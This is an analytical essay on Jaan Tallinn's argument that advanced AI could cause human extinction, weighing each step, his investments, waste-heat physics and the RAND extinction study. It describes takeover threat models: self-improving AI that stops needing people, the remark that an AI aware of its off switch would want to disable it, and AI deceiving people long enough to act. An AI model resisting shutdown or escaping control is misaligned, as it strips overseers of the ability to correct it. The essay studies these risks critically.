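# Jaan Tallinn's case that advanced AI poses an extinction risk

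## Jaan Tallinn and the argument in outline

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype, has argued since about 2009 that artificial intelligence could end human life. In his argument, the AI only has to be more capable than people, give their survival no weight in what it does, and be able to carry on without them. It does not have to be conscious or hate anyone.

Tallinn studied physics at the University of Tartu and wrote computer games for about a decade. He and his colleagues then worked with the entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis on the file-sharing program Kazaa and then on Skype. He sold his Skype shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Much of his work since then has been on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential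 Risk at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. A couple of years later he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation led by the physicist Max Tegmark. He was also an early investor in DeepMind (which Google later bought) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), two of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

### What Tallinn took from Yudkowsky

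In about 2007, while he was still at Skype and wondering what to do next, Tallinn read an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist in California, predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years, when machines overtook the human mind. Yudkowsky had written more than a thousand other pieces. According to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, Tallinn wrote a program to collect them, put them in order and format them for his phone, then spent most of a year reading them. He emailed Yudkowsky, and in 2009 they talked for four hours in a café near San Francisco. Afterwards Tallinn gave $5,000 to the Singularity Institute, the small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, which is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

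In a 2015 interview with the online magazine Edge, Tallinn said that he had absorbed other people's arguments, repackaged them in his own words and lent them his reputation. He mainly took from Yudkowsky the idea that powerful AI will not turn out well by default, and that people have to work to bring about a good outcome.

Tallinn argues against assuming that new technology will turn out well, though the assumption has decent grounds, since most technology has turned out well for most people. In his view, technology is neutral and has looked good because markets reward those who make what people want. That feedback weakens as technology grows more powerful, and it may be missing where development happens outside the market, as in the military. Once the feedback can't be relied on, somebody has to think ahead. He wants more reports like LA-602, in which Manhattan Project scientists calculated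 whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere.

The comparison slightly overstates how well AI is understood. The physicists had equations for the reaction they feared, but nobody has equally well-established equations for the behaviour of a machine smarter than its makers. Tallinn's case therefore has to rest on a chain of reasoning, and each step needs to be examined separately.

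### The six steps

1. People dominate Earth through their intelligence. This is an empirical claim about the past and the present.
2. AI can surpass that intelligence. This is empirical too, though it is a forecast.
3. We do not know how to make such an AI care about what we need. This is an empirical claim about the state of research, and research could make it false.
4. The AI may come to need nothing from us. This is conditional on step 2, and on machines taking over physical work as well as mental work.
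5. It would then reshape the world for its own purposes. This is conditional on steps 2 to 4.
6. People cannot live in what results. This is conditional on step 5, but it contains a physical question that anyone can study now.

The first step of Tallinn's argument, as he gives it in the Edge interview, is that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, not their speed or their limbs. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their future depends on what people decide. The weakness of this step is that Tallinn does not define "intelligence". A clever person alone in a forest controls very little, and people run the planet through tools, institutions and knowledge that millions of them have accumulated. The step holds if the term covers all of these. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, therefore means AI that outperforms people at nearly all the mental work that gives them control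 of the world, such as organising, inventing and persuading, and not just at a game like chess.

When Tallinn started reading Yudkowsky, each AI system was good at one thing, and the second step was close to pure speculation. By April 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, he could point to AI agents that write much of the software for training the next generation of AI, and to chip designers who use AI to design the chips it runs on. Recursive self-improvement is this kind of loop, where AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Tallinn compares it to an epidemic, where more virus means more infections and so more virus. If the rate of progress is proportional to the capability already reached, capability grows exponentially. But each advance might also be harder to find than the last, in which case progress could slow down even as the loop continues. The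 second step doesn't require explosive growth, and would still be true if AI surpassed people gradually over thirty years.

The third step is about alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people want from it. Tallinn often says that developers grow AI rather than build it, because a training process produces a model and the staff then run tests to find out what they have made. He fears that the result could be indifferent rather than hostile, pursuing a goal without giving human survival any weight. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that the danger comes from competence, because a very capable system could steer the world towards something people do not quite want. His most everyday example, from the Popular Science profile, is a thermostat. Nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious, but one that holds a room at minus 30 degrees is a serious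 problem for whoever is inside. In step 3, "care" means only giving human needs some weight when choosing what to do.

In 2015 Tallinn set out two requirements for AI. It has to be beneficial, so that more competence makes things better by human standards, and it has to be robust, so that it stays on course once it starts to develop further generations of AI itself. A system could be beneficial when it is released and still go off course years later.

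As evidence that the problem is not getting the attention it needs, he and Hsu compared rough spending figures on Manifold: about $1 trillion a year for AI infrastructure and training, and at most $1 billion for safety research. Tallinn added that such spending is hard to count and that the figure depends a lot on what one calls safety. The thousand-to-one ratio is some evidence about priorities but much weaker evidence about how hard the problem is, since finding the missing idea might not take much money.

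Step 4 introduces self-sustaining AI, Tallinn's term for AI that can maintain, extend and improve itself and its infrastructure without human help. People do not trade with ants or rabbits, he says, because they need nothing that ants or rabbits produce, and a sufficiently capable AI might likewise need nothing from the human economy. Step 5 adds goals that require land, energy or materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustration is an AI that aims to make as many paper clips as possible and uses the atoms in human bodies to do it. In step 6 the machines' surroundings become unsuitable for living things, for instance because of waste heat from computing and other energy use.

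Much of the disagreement about Tallinn's argument concerns the gap between steps 3 and 5. Not knowing how to make an AI care does not mean that it will not care. Training might instil some regard for people without anyone understanding how, and an extremely powerful AI might need only a little regard for them to leave them a planet. To close the gap, Tallinn needs a further premise, that goals that leave room for people are so rare among those an AI could end up with that nobody should expect to hit one by luck. This is a stronger form of the idea from Yudkowsky. That a good outcome is "not the default" can mean that it is not guaranteed, which hardly anyone would deny, or that it is unlikely without a breakthrough, which plenty of people do deny. In the 2015 interview Tallinn said only that the default outcome is "not necessarily good", but step 5 depends on the stronger reading because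 it uses the word "would".

Chains like this one are also sensitive to small differences of opinion. Suppose someone accepts step 1 outright and gives each of the other five a 90 percent chance, assuming the steps before it hold. The whole chain then has a 59 percent chance of holding. At 70 percent a step, it has a 17 percent chance. Tallinn says he doesn't offer detailed scenarios because added detail makes a story less probable. Other routes to disaster are conceivable, so the chain's probability is not quite the same as what people in the field informally call P(doom), a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable disaster. A timeline is a separate estimate of when AI of a stated level will arrive, so a person can expect superhuman AI next year and still think that it will probably go well.

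Some of Tallinn's early critics objected to his timing and priorities rather than to any of the six steps in his argument. The Popular Science profile mentions people who thought it too early to plan restraints for a superintelligence that nobody yet understood, and others who thought the subject drew attention away from present harms such as biased algorithms. Terah Lyons, then head of the Partnership on AI, which works on AI safety and related issues, warned of building "a world that we don't want to live in" if the near-term problems go unaddressed. These objections could be entirely right even if every step of the argument is true.

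### The investor's conflict of interest

A different complaint is that Tallinn grows rich on the technology he warns against. In September 2026, the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости summed up a Wall Street Journal profile with a headline saying that he earns billions from a technology he fears (*WSJ о Яне Таллинне*, 2026).

Fortune (2020) cited an estimate of $900 million for Tallinn's net worth in 2019, before Anthropic existed. In September 2026 Estonia's best-known rich list ranked him first with €10.3 billion, counting his share of Anthropic for the first time, according to Деловые ведомости's *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026). Two months later Anthropic's stock market listing had lifted the estimate to €15.5 billion, as Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) reported, and Forbes put him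 above $20 billion. None of these totals lists the Anthropic stake separately. Raivo Sormunen, one of the rich list's compilers, said only that the stake makes up most of Tallinn's wealth, in a radio discussion, Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*. Hsu once asked Tallinn about an AI-generated figure of about $10 billion, warning that it "could be totally wrong", and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it.

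One suspicion is that Tallinn's investment in AI makes him exaggerate. Some critics see stark predictions about AI as product hype, and others think the biggest developers call for rules to protect their lead. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reported that the BBC noted both views when it interviewed Tallinn in December 2026.

Both the order of events and Tallinn's policy positions are evidence against the charge of hype. He held his view by 2009, about twelve years before he invested in Anthropic, and his first cheque in the field went to a nonprofit that was warning about AI. In the BBC interview he called for a halt to AI training and welcomed the US government's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Those would be odd positions to take if he were trying to promote its products.

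The charge that Tallinn is protecting a lead is harder to rebut. He would let current models stay in use during a halt, which would freeze the current ranking of AI companies with Anthropic near the top. But investors in a company like Anthropic are paying for models that do not exist yet, so a halt would probably cost them more than a frozen ranking would earn them.

Tallinn concedes part of the hype charge as it applies to others. On Manifold he said that company leaders who acknowledge the risk gain legitimacy with their staff, many of whom believe in it. He saw the billions that Mark Zuckerberg has paid for AI talent as some evidence that dismissing the risk costs money. So alarm has commercial value, at least in hiring. But Tallinn is "pretty sure" that many of these leaders mean what they say.

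The opposite suspicion is that his investments make him too lenient with AI companies. Tallinn has given three replies: investing gives him a voice in the companies, his money displaces that of investors who do not care about safety, and he turned down a seat on Anthropic's board.

Tallinn says he now has little influence over Anthropic. When Hsu asked in April 2026 whether he had helped to persuade the company to hold back its Mythos model, he answered "not directly". He explained that each stakeholder counts for less as the company grows, and that events move too fast for someone who lives elsewhere to follow. He does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do. He declined a board seat because he saw a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute. That was scrupulous, but it is hard to reconcile with the first reply, since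 he gave up the formal vote and kept the shares that create the conflict.

Displacement works only if someone else would have supplied the money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, which raised $124 million in 2021. If other investors were willing to fund the company, he displaced one of them and it would have existed anyway; otherwise, he helped to create another competitor. His own history of the field suggests that more competitors can undermine safety. He told Hsu that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind once hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to work on safety, but the plan failed after OpenAI, Anthropic and others entered the race. In 2023 Tallinn told the news site Semafor that a safety-focused company was a good thing to have, but that backing one was also proliferation, and that he was not sure anyone should be doing such work.

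In 2024 Tallinn said he had always been a small investor. That is a strange description of the lead investor in Anthropic's first round, but it is fair in one sense. Even if his entire fortune had been Anthropic stock in the autumn of 2026, he would have owned roughly 1 percent of the company, whose latest valuation was close to $2 trillion, according to Äripäev. But this weakens his defence, because his small stake gives him little influence over the company and still exposes him to temptation, since it makes up most of his wealth.

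Tallinn explains some people's calm about AI by their financial interests, alluding to Upton Sinclair's remark about men whose jobs depend on not understanding something. It is fair to apply the same test to him. His interests matter little for the six steps of his argument, because anyone can check those without trusting him. They matter more when he reports what he has seen or heard himself. On Manifold, he guessed that 10 or 15 percent of the people at the core of some big AI companies would welcome a successor to humanity, and his only illustration was a conversation with a researcher he did not name. Nobody outside those companies can check that number, so how far to believe it depends on how far one trusts Tallinn.

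## How an indifferent AI could make Earth unliveable

In steps 5 and 6 of Tallinn's argument, an AI that needs nothing from people kills them without attacking them. It builds what it wants on Earth, and people die from the resulting changes to the planet. The more familiar accounts of AI disaster are more violent. For example, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes people using AI to make weapons, and a rogue AI that develops pathogens or cripples infrastructure.

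### Harm without malice

Repeating Stuart Russell's point about competence, Tallinn said on Edge in 2015 that an AI does not have to be "malevolent or angry at humans" to be dangerous. A clumsy system with a slightly wrong goal does little damage before someone corrects it, but a very competent one achieves that goal in full.

Tallinn gave the example of the freezing thermostat at a Cambridge dinner that Popular Science described in 2018. The conversation had turned to whether AI could have rights. Tallinn thought the question confused intelligence with consciousness, and said the important thing is "what AI does".

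The thermostat analogy deals with consciousness, but it fits step 5 poorly. Somebody chose the thermostat's setting, and temperature is the only thing it controls. In step 5, the temperature changes as a side effect of the AI doing something else. A closer analogy would be a person locked in a cold store whose thermostat is correctly set for storing fish.

### AI as an environmental risk

*AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), an essay Tallinn wrote with Huw Price, opens by comparing AI to a suspicious package that might blow up. By 2018 he was also calling AI an environmental risk. He meant this literally, and he also liked the phrase for diplomatic reasons. Everyone needs the same air and similar temperatures, so Chinese and Western officials could discuss the risk of losing them without first agreeing about human rights.

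In a 2020 conversation with Hsu (*Jaan Tallinn*, Manifold), Tallinn said he had been trying to "reframe AI risk in terms of concern about the environment". He pointed out that climate forecasts for the next 50 or 100 years rest on an unstated assumption that people will still control the climate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he said that "almost all of the existential risks would manifest themselves as environmental problems". Even an asteroid would hit very few people directly and would kill mainly by making the planet uninhabitable.

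The philosopher Émile Torres made the same comparison, without mentioning Tallinn, in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022). Torres argued that superintelligence threatens every species and called for a protest movement like Extinction Rebellion. In one of the essay's examples, people tell an AI to cure cancer, and it turns the whole planet into cancer laboratories.

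Tallinn explains the danger using an image from the mathematician Andrew Critch. On a graph with one axis for each condition on Earth, such as temperature or humidity, the planet's history is a line. A narrow tunnel around the line contains the conditions that people can survive. "The game is, don't touch the wall," Tallinn told Hsu. Human bodies need breathable air, fresh water, food and a fairly small range of temperatures. A change of 100 degrees, tiny by astronomical standards, would kill everyone. Machines can operate in a much wider range of conditions, which is why people send robots into space and radioactive areas.

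People have also made Earth less liveable, but they suffer when crops fail, and that gives them a reason to stop. An AI that works equally well in a desert or a vacuum wouldn't have that reason.

Tallinn thinks such an AI might get rid of the atmosphere, because most engineering is probably easier in a vacuum and waste heat would escape more easily. He asked Hsu to correct him on the second reason, which is only half right. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and greenhouse gases slow that loss. But a single hot machine usually cools faster in moving air or water. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), a paper on the heat that computing produces, calls a vacuum "a great thermal insulator".

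Critch also coined the term "prepotent AI" for AI that changes the environment at least as much as humanity has and that nobody can stop. Tallinn concludes that its effects would be at least as big as the ones people already worry about. That follows, but it doesn't establish step 6, because the human population kept growing while people changed the planet on that scale. The changes would have to be larger, or come too fast for anyone to adapt. Tallinn argues that they could come much faster, because electronics can run up to a billion times faster than brains, so climate change might become a problem of today instead of the century. But faster thinking wouldn't speed up every part of building, such as waiting for concrete to set.

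### Competition for land

Tallinn gave his most down-to-earth example on Manifold in April 2026. He described an economy that shifts from serving people to serving AI, until data centres and farms compete for land "and agriculture will lose". People might then starve. As machines take over jobs, there is less economic incentive to provide for the people who lost them, which in turn increases the incentive to replace the remaining workers.

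The example depends on people losing their jobs. Hungry people will pay almost anything for food, so as farmland gets scarce, food prices rise and farmers can bid more for land. Farmers are outbid only if people have no money left for food. Governments can also reserve land for farming, as long as they can enforce it.

Powering data centres could take up a lot of land, even though the buildings take up little. Today's solar farms deliver very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. Covering all the world's cropland and pasture, about 48 million square kilometres, with solar farms would supply about 24 times as much energy as people use now. Solar farms would presumably be built in deserts first, since desert land is sunny and cheap. Still, a solar-powered AI economy that used a few dozen times today's energy would be hard to fit on the land that people can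 spare.

### LA-602 and the waste-heat calculation

Nuclear power needs much less land, but it adds heat. This part of step 6 can be checked with the kind of calculation that Tallinn admires in LA-602, the Manhattan Project report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

The physicists feared that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the fusion would release enough energy to keep the reaction spreading. They compared the energy the reaction would gain with the energy it would lose, and found that it would die out. Tallinn told the Future of Life Institute that, if he remembered correctly, they had a threefold margin. He added that the scientists made a mistake in their next very important calculation, about the yield of a thermonuclear bomb. On Edge, he said the analysis was done six months before the first nuclear test. The report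 is dated August 1946, a year after the test, but the physicists had studied the question beforehand.

Tallinn also cites LA-602 in reply to people who say there have always been doomsayers. He told Hsu in 2020 that nobody could sensibly have walked in on those physicists and told them to stop calculating for that reason.

The following illustration is not Tallinn's. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and people use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of energy, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose that energy use grows to 600 times today's level and that the energy comes from non-solar sources such as nuclear fusion. The waste heat is then 1.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 10 percent on top of the sunlight. Earth has to warm up until it radiates 10 percent more. Since radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature T, the warming is:

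ΔT = T × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1]

The term in brackets is 0.024. Earth radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin (minus 18 °C), so it would warm by 0.024 × 255, or about 6 °C. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice would add to this warming.

Published work supports these inputs. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts energy use at 633 exajoules a year and assumes that Earth absorbs 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. Converted to watts, these figures match the two above. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses the same formula but starts from the temperature of the surface, which gives nearly 7 °C. The paper also tests the formula on the heat that industry might release in the United States and western Europe by 2100. The result is 0.36 °C of warming, slightly below the 0.44 to 0.54 °C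 given by detailed climate simulations.

Balbi and Lingam also show that waste heat is a small problem now. It adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere.

How soon it becomes a large problem depends on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to 600 times today's use (about 6 °C warmer) | Years to 1,500 times (moist greenhouse) | Years to 11,000 times (surface at 100 °C) |
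|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 640 | 735 | 935 |
| 2.3 percent | 280 | 320 | 410 |
| 15 percent | 46 | 52 | 67 |
| Doubling | 9.2 | 10.6 | 13.4 |

The moist greenhouse threshold comes from *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), which includes a deliberately simple model as a sample project. In that model, Earth starts losing its water permanently once data centres add 60 watts per square metre. The last column uses Nachtrieb and Smith's limit, the boiling point of water, which is not far from Tallinn's change of 100 degrees. The top row agrees with Balbi and Lingam's finding that growth of about 1 percent a year would end habitability within roughly 1,000 years.

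The choice of threshold hardly matters, because at yearly doubling the planet goes from 6 °C of warming to boiling in about four years. The growth rate matters much more, since it determines whether the problem affects people alive today or only their distant descendants.

Growth has been slow so far. Nachtrieb and Smith give an average of 2.14 percent a year from 1964 to 2024, and at that rate 6 °C of warming is about three centuries away. Using figures for data centres, they estimate that AI's electricity use is growing by 15 percent a year, but from only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. At that rate AI alone would take more than 80 years to produce the extra 10 percent of heat. Forecasts like these have also been wrong before. In the 1960s the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated that human heat would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years if growth continued at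 the rate at the time. Growth slowed, and at the average rate since 1964 that point is about 400 years away.

World energy use has never doubled every year. For it to do so, machines would have to build power stations and more machines without waiting for people. How AI could come to control so much industry is a separate question. Physics does not rule out such rapid growth, since duckweed can double its mass in a few days. Tallinn compares it to the growth of grass, which does not need an economy.

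Yearly doubling would also leave little time to react. After five years, waste heat would be enough to warm the planet by only about 0.3 °C. It would reach the 6 °C level a little over four years later and the 12 °C level a year after that. The oceans would absorb some of the heat at first, so the actual warming would lag behind. Warming of 6 °C would be a catastrophe but probably not extinction, because some people could retreat towards the poles, so step 6 requires the growth to continue beyond that level.

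If fusion power worked, it would have plenty of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, the heavy hydrogen that fusion reactors would burn, to last about 40 million years at 600 times today's energy use. Solar power would add less heat than fusion, because most of the sunlight that hits the ground turns into heat anyway. Solar panels add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. If perfect panels reflect 10 percent of the light and Earth reflects 30 percent, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives extra heat equal to about a fifth of the power collected. Panels that turn only a fifth of the light into electricity would add about as much heat as the electricity they supply, so solar power would lose most of its advantage.

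### The RAND study

In 2025 three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study that seems to contradict Tallinn. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not count as extinction.

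The team dismissed nuclear war as a way to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and they could not irradiate all the farmland. The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100 percent. To cause extinction, an AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

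The third scenario is the closest to Tallinn's. The team thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would leave nowhere habitable. In its report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team was unsure what part AI would play.

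They concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe people out:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough

Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". If an AI must aim for extinction to cause it, step 5 cannot lead to step 6, because an indifferent AI has no such aim. But the team requires that aim for the gases because nobody could make enough of them without hiding the work from human observers, which assumes that those observers could stop it. An AI that already ran the chemical industry would not need to hide, and could release the gases as a by-product. The study is good evidence that AI could not kill everyone by accident while people are in charge, but much weaker evidence about what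 happens once they are not. Tallinn has the same complaint about climate forecasts.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND looked at only three methods and that an AI would take control before it killed everyone. Its example is the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people and after which a country of 9 million surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked. This is a fair criticism, but the Dutch survived their surrender, partly because an occupier has uses for a working population. The example supports Tallinn only if the AI has no such use for people, which is step 4.

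### Could an AI build elsewhere, or spare Earth?

In his 2020 conversation with Hsu, Tallinn himself raised the objection that almost all the resources in the universe lie outside Earth, and he said he expects AI to be interested almost entirely in those. He replied that, by default, AI would use as much of this planet as it could to reach them.

Space does have advantages for machines that produce a lot of heat. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving data centres into orbit, where radiators could send their heat into space, and cites a SpaceX proposal for up to one million satellites. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* warns that the launches heat Earth, so each data centre has to run long enough to offset the heating from its launch. A durable data centre could presumably do so.

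Tallinn's reply is therefore weaker than it looks. If machines could copy themselves from material on the Moon or the asteroids, an AI might need only a few launches and would not have to strip Earth first. But an indifferent AI could still use Earth as well, just as a company that opens a second mine has no need to close the first. Building in space could even harm Earth, if enough solar collectors blocked its sunlight.

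The other objection is that "humans might be very cheap to keep around", which Tallinn called crazy but would not be very surprised to find true. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, based on the figures in Nachtrieb and Smith, so an AI that collected all the rest could leave people their daylight and give up almost no energy. Hsu thought that a "little sliver of difference" in an AI's character might decide whether people survive.

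Tallinn added that even an AI that doesn't care about people might have a reason to spare them. He took the idea from a short story by Scott Alexander, in which a newly built AI reasons that it is probably not the first in the universe. Because it may one day have to cooperate with other AIs, it concludes that it should be nice to weaker agents when it gives up little by doing so.

Sparing Earth would be a small sacrifice for the AI only later on. At the start, nearly all its resources would be on Earth, so leaving the planet alone would mean giving up most of its growth. If several AIs were competing, one that held back might lose out to the others. An AI that cared slightly about people might also keep only a few of them, in a sealed habitat. Even so, this is the stronger of the two objections, because Tallinn has not shown that training would produce complete indifference.

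### Where the environmental comparison fails

An advanced AI could make plans, which pollution cannot do. Tallinn draws a similar distinction between AI and engineered viruses. He told the Future of Life Institute that a virus can cause a pandemic but is "not going to do a strategy", which gives people some advantage over it. Torres notes that a superintelligence, unlike any past technology, would be an agent in its own right.

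An indifferent AI could be harder to restrain than polluting companies were, because the owners of those companies also needed a liveable planet. Tallinn thinks there are lessons in the environmental movement's victories over such companies in the 1970s and 1980s, and he counts the repair of the ozone layer among the United Nations' successes. Governments could measure the harm from ozone-damaging chemicals, cut production step by step and check whether it was working, because the chemicals did not react to the restrictions. An AI that understood what its makers were doing might resist them. Tallinn said on Edge that once such a system works out that it has an off switch, it has a reason to disable it.

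## Why people might lose the ability to stop it

Tallinn now rests his case mainly on steps 2 to 4, in which AI surpasses people, nobody knows how to make it care about them, and it stops needing them. He said on Manifold in April 2026 that people keep AI in check mainly because it still lacks some of their abilities, and that this protection goes away as AI acquires those abilities. He illustrated this with a story about an ordinary economy. He called the story "probably not very likely" because it has too many steps, but easy to understand.

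### AI that builds its successors

Tallinn's argument starts with recursive self-improvement. His usual example is AI that writes code for training its successors, though he admits this is a simplification because coding is not the central part of making a model. He predicted such a loop in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an email exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He wrote that software teams are always looking for programming talent, so a team with an early version of a general AI would use it as a programmer.

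Better chips take longer than better software to feed back into AI development, because somebody has to manufacture them. Tallinn thinks that software in a data centre might eventually improve itself without waiting for new chips. In December 2026 he warned that models could begin to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

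Tallinn expects exponential growth from this loop, but that depends on how quickly new advances get harder to find. One test, from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is whether doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is fixed.

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose AI does all the research, algorithms that are twice as good do twice as much of it per year, and each doubling of the total research done so far makes the algorithms 2^r times as good. Each doubling in quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If r is 2, ten doublings take about 3.3 years. If r is 1, they take ten years, which is Tallinn's exponential. If r is a half, they take more than a thousand years, even though AI is still doing all the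 research.

Recent data suggest that progress has sped up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the standard formulas would suggest a slowdown. This is good evidence for step 2, but it doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because a few good ideas from human researchers could produce the same curve.

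Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability, and it has little to do with whether AI could run a mine. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches skills such as coding. Kaplan's example, as Dina reported, was that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, about 0.876 against 0.902. Yet o3 was better at mathematics and programming.

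### The company with nobody in it

Tallinn told Hsu that people who find a self-improving AI hard to imagine should imagine a self-improving AI company instead. The company automates one job after another and fires the people who did them, until it replaces even the chief executive. It then has no people left, but it keeps developing AI as before.

This example doesn't require a machine to rebel, and people could still stop the company. It has shareholders, a bank, a landlord and an electricity supplier even without employees, and a court can freeze its accounts. So Tallinn extends the story to the rest of the economy, which turns towards serving AI because doing so is profitable. Robots replace the people who build data centres, and eventually the police and soldiers who guard them. Only then, he says, might people be unable to resist the spread of data centres. The robot guards matter more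 to the argument than the company without employees, because until they are in place a government can still send people to shut a data centre down.

Tallinn argues that companies would go along with this because they are competing. A company needs an impressive new model to attract the revenue and investment that fund the next one, and it works faster if AI does more of the research and people check less of it. Staff and ideas move between the leading companies, so none of them is far ahead. If one company stops, the others carry on without it. They might all prefer that everyone go slowly, but each is better off racing whatever the others do.

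Several companies say they will manage the danger by using their AI's labour for safety research when the time comes. Robert Wiblin noted in his introduction to an October 2025 interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that none of them had committed to using a particular share of that labour for safety.

Some events since then count against Tallinn's account of the race, though less than they seem to. The heads of Anthropic and DeepMind both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026, and in November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits for the whole industry. People who think they can't slow down alone would be expected to make such proposals. Anthropic's decision to delay the release of its Mythos model is a better counterexample, and Tallinn called it the first serious one. But a company can use an unreleased model internally, including to build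 the next one, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow the loop.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that races reward recklessness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted rivals that had serious accidents. Caution was rewarded there because the accidents were visible and the companies responsible faced the consequences. That would not work for a mistake that shows up late and can't be undone. Still, Tallinn himself gives human cloning as an example of people resisting commercial pressure. They mostly left it alone, though someone could surely have built a profitable company on it.

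### Tools instead of agents

In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky asked why anyone would let a powerful AI act in the world at all. He imagined a program that works like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action, score that outcome against what the user wants, and display the best option. The user would then decide what to do.

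Tallinn replied that such a program is unstable, because anyone could add a short loop that carries out its recommendations. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the program for data to send over the internet to reduce atmospheric oxygen. He also expected competing groups to cut the time their systems spend waiting for a person, the same pressure that empties the company in his later story.

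Karnofsky granted that the loop was probably easy to add. But he didn't think a sensible owner would add it, and he thought a malicious one would simply ask the program how to take over the world. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was on the phone call that started the exchange. He suspected that "defusing a bomb" might not fit what actually happened.

Tallinn has turned out to be right about what people would do. Karnofsky thought that connecting a route planner to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but Waymo now runs taxis without drivers, and AI companies sell agents that use computers for their customers. Karnofsky's technical point still holds, since a program that only gives advice is still possible, but it would need protection from commercial pressure to let it act. Karnofsky has since become more worried, and argued on his blog, Cold Takes,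 that AIs no smarter than people could still defeat humanity by outnumbering it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed a more sophisticated version of the tool idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a goal. He argued that separate AI services could automate each of the tasks that make up research and development, including the task of developing new services. Together, these services could do everything a general intelligence can do. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, describe how automating AI research leads to "recursive technology improvement".

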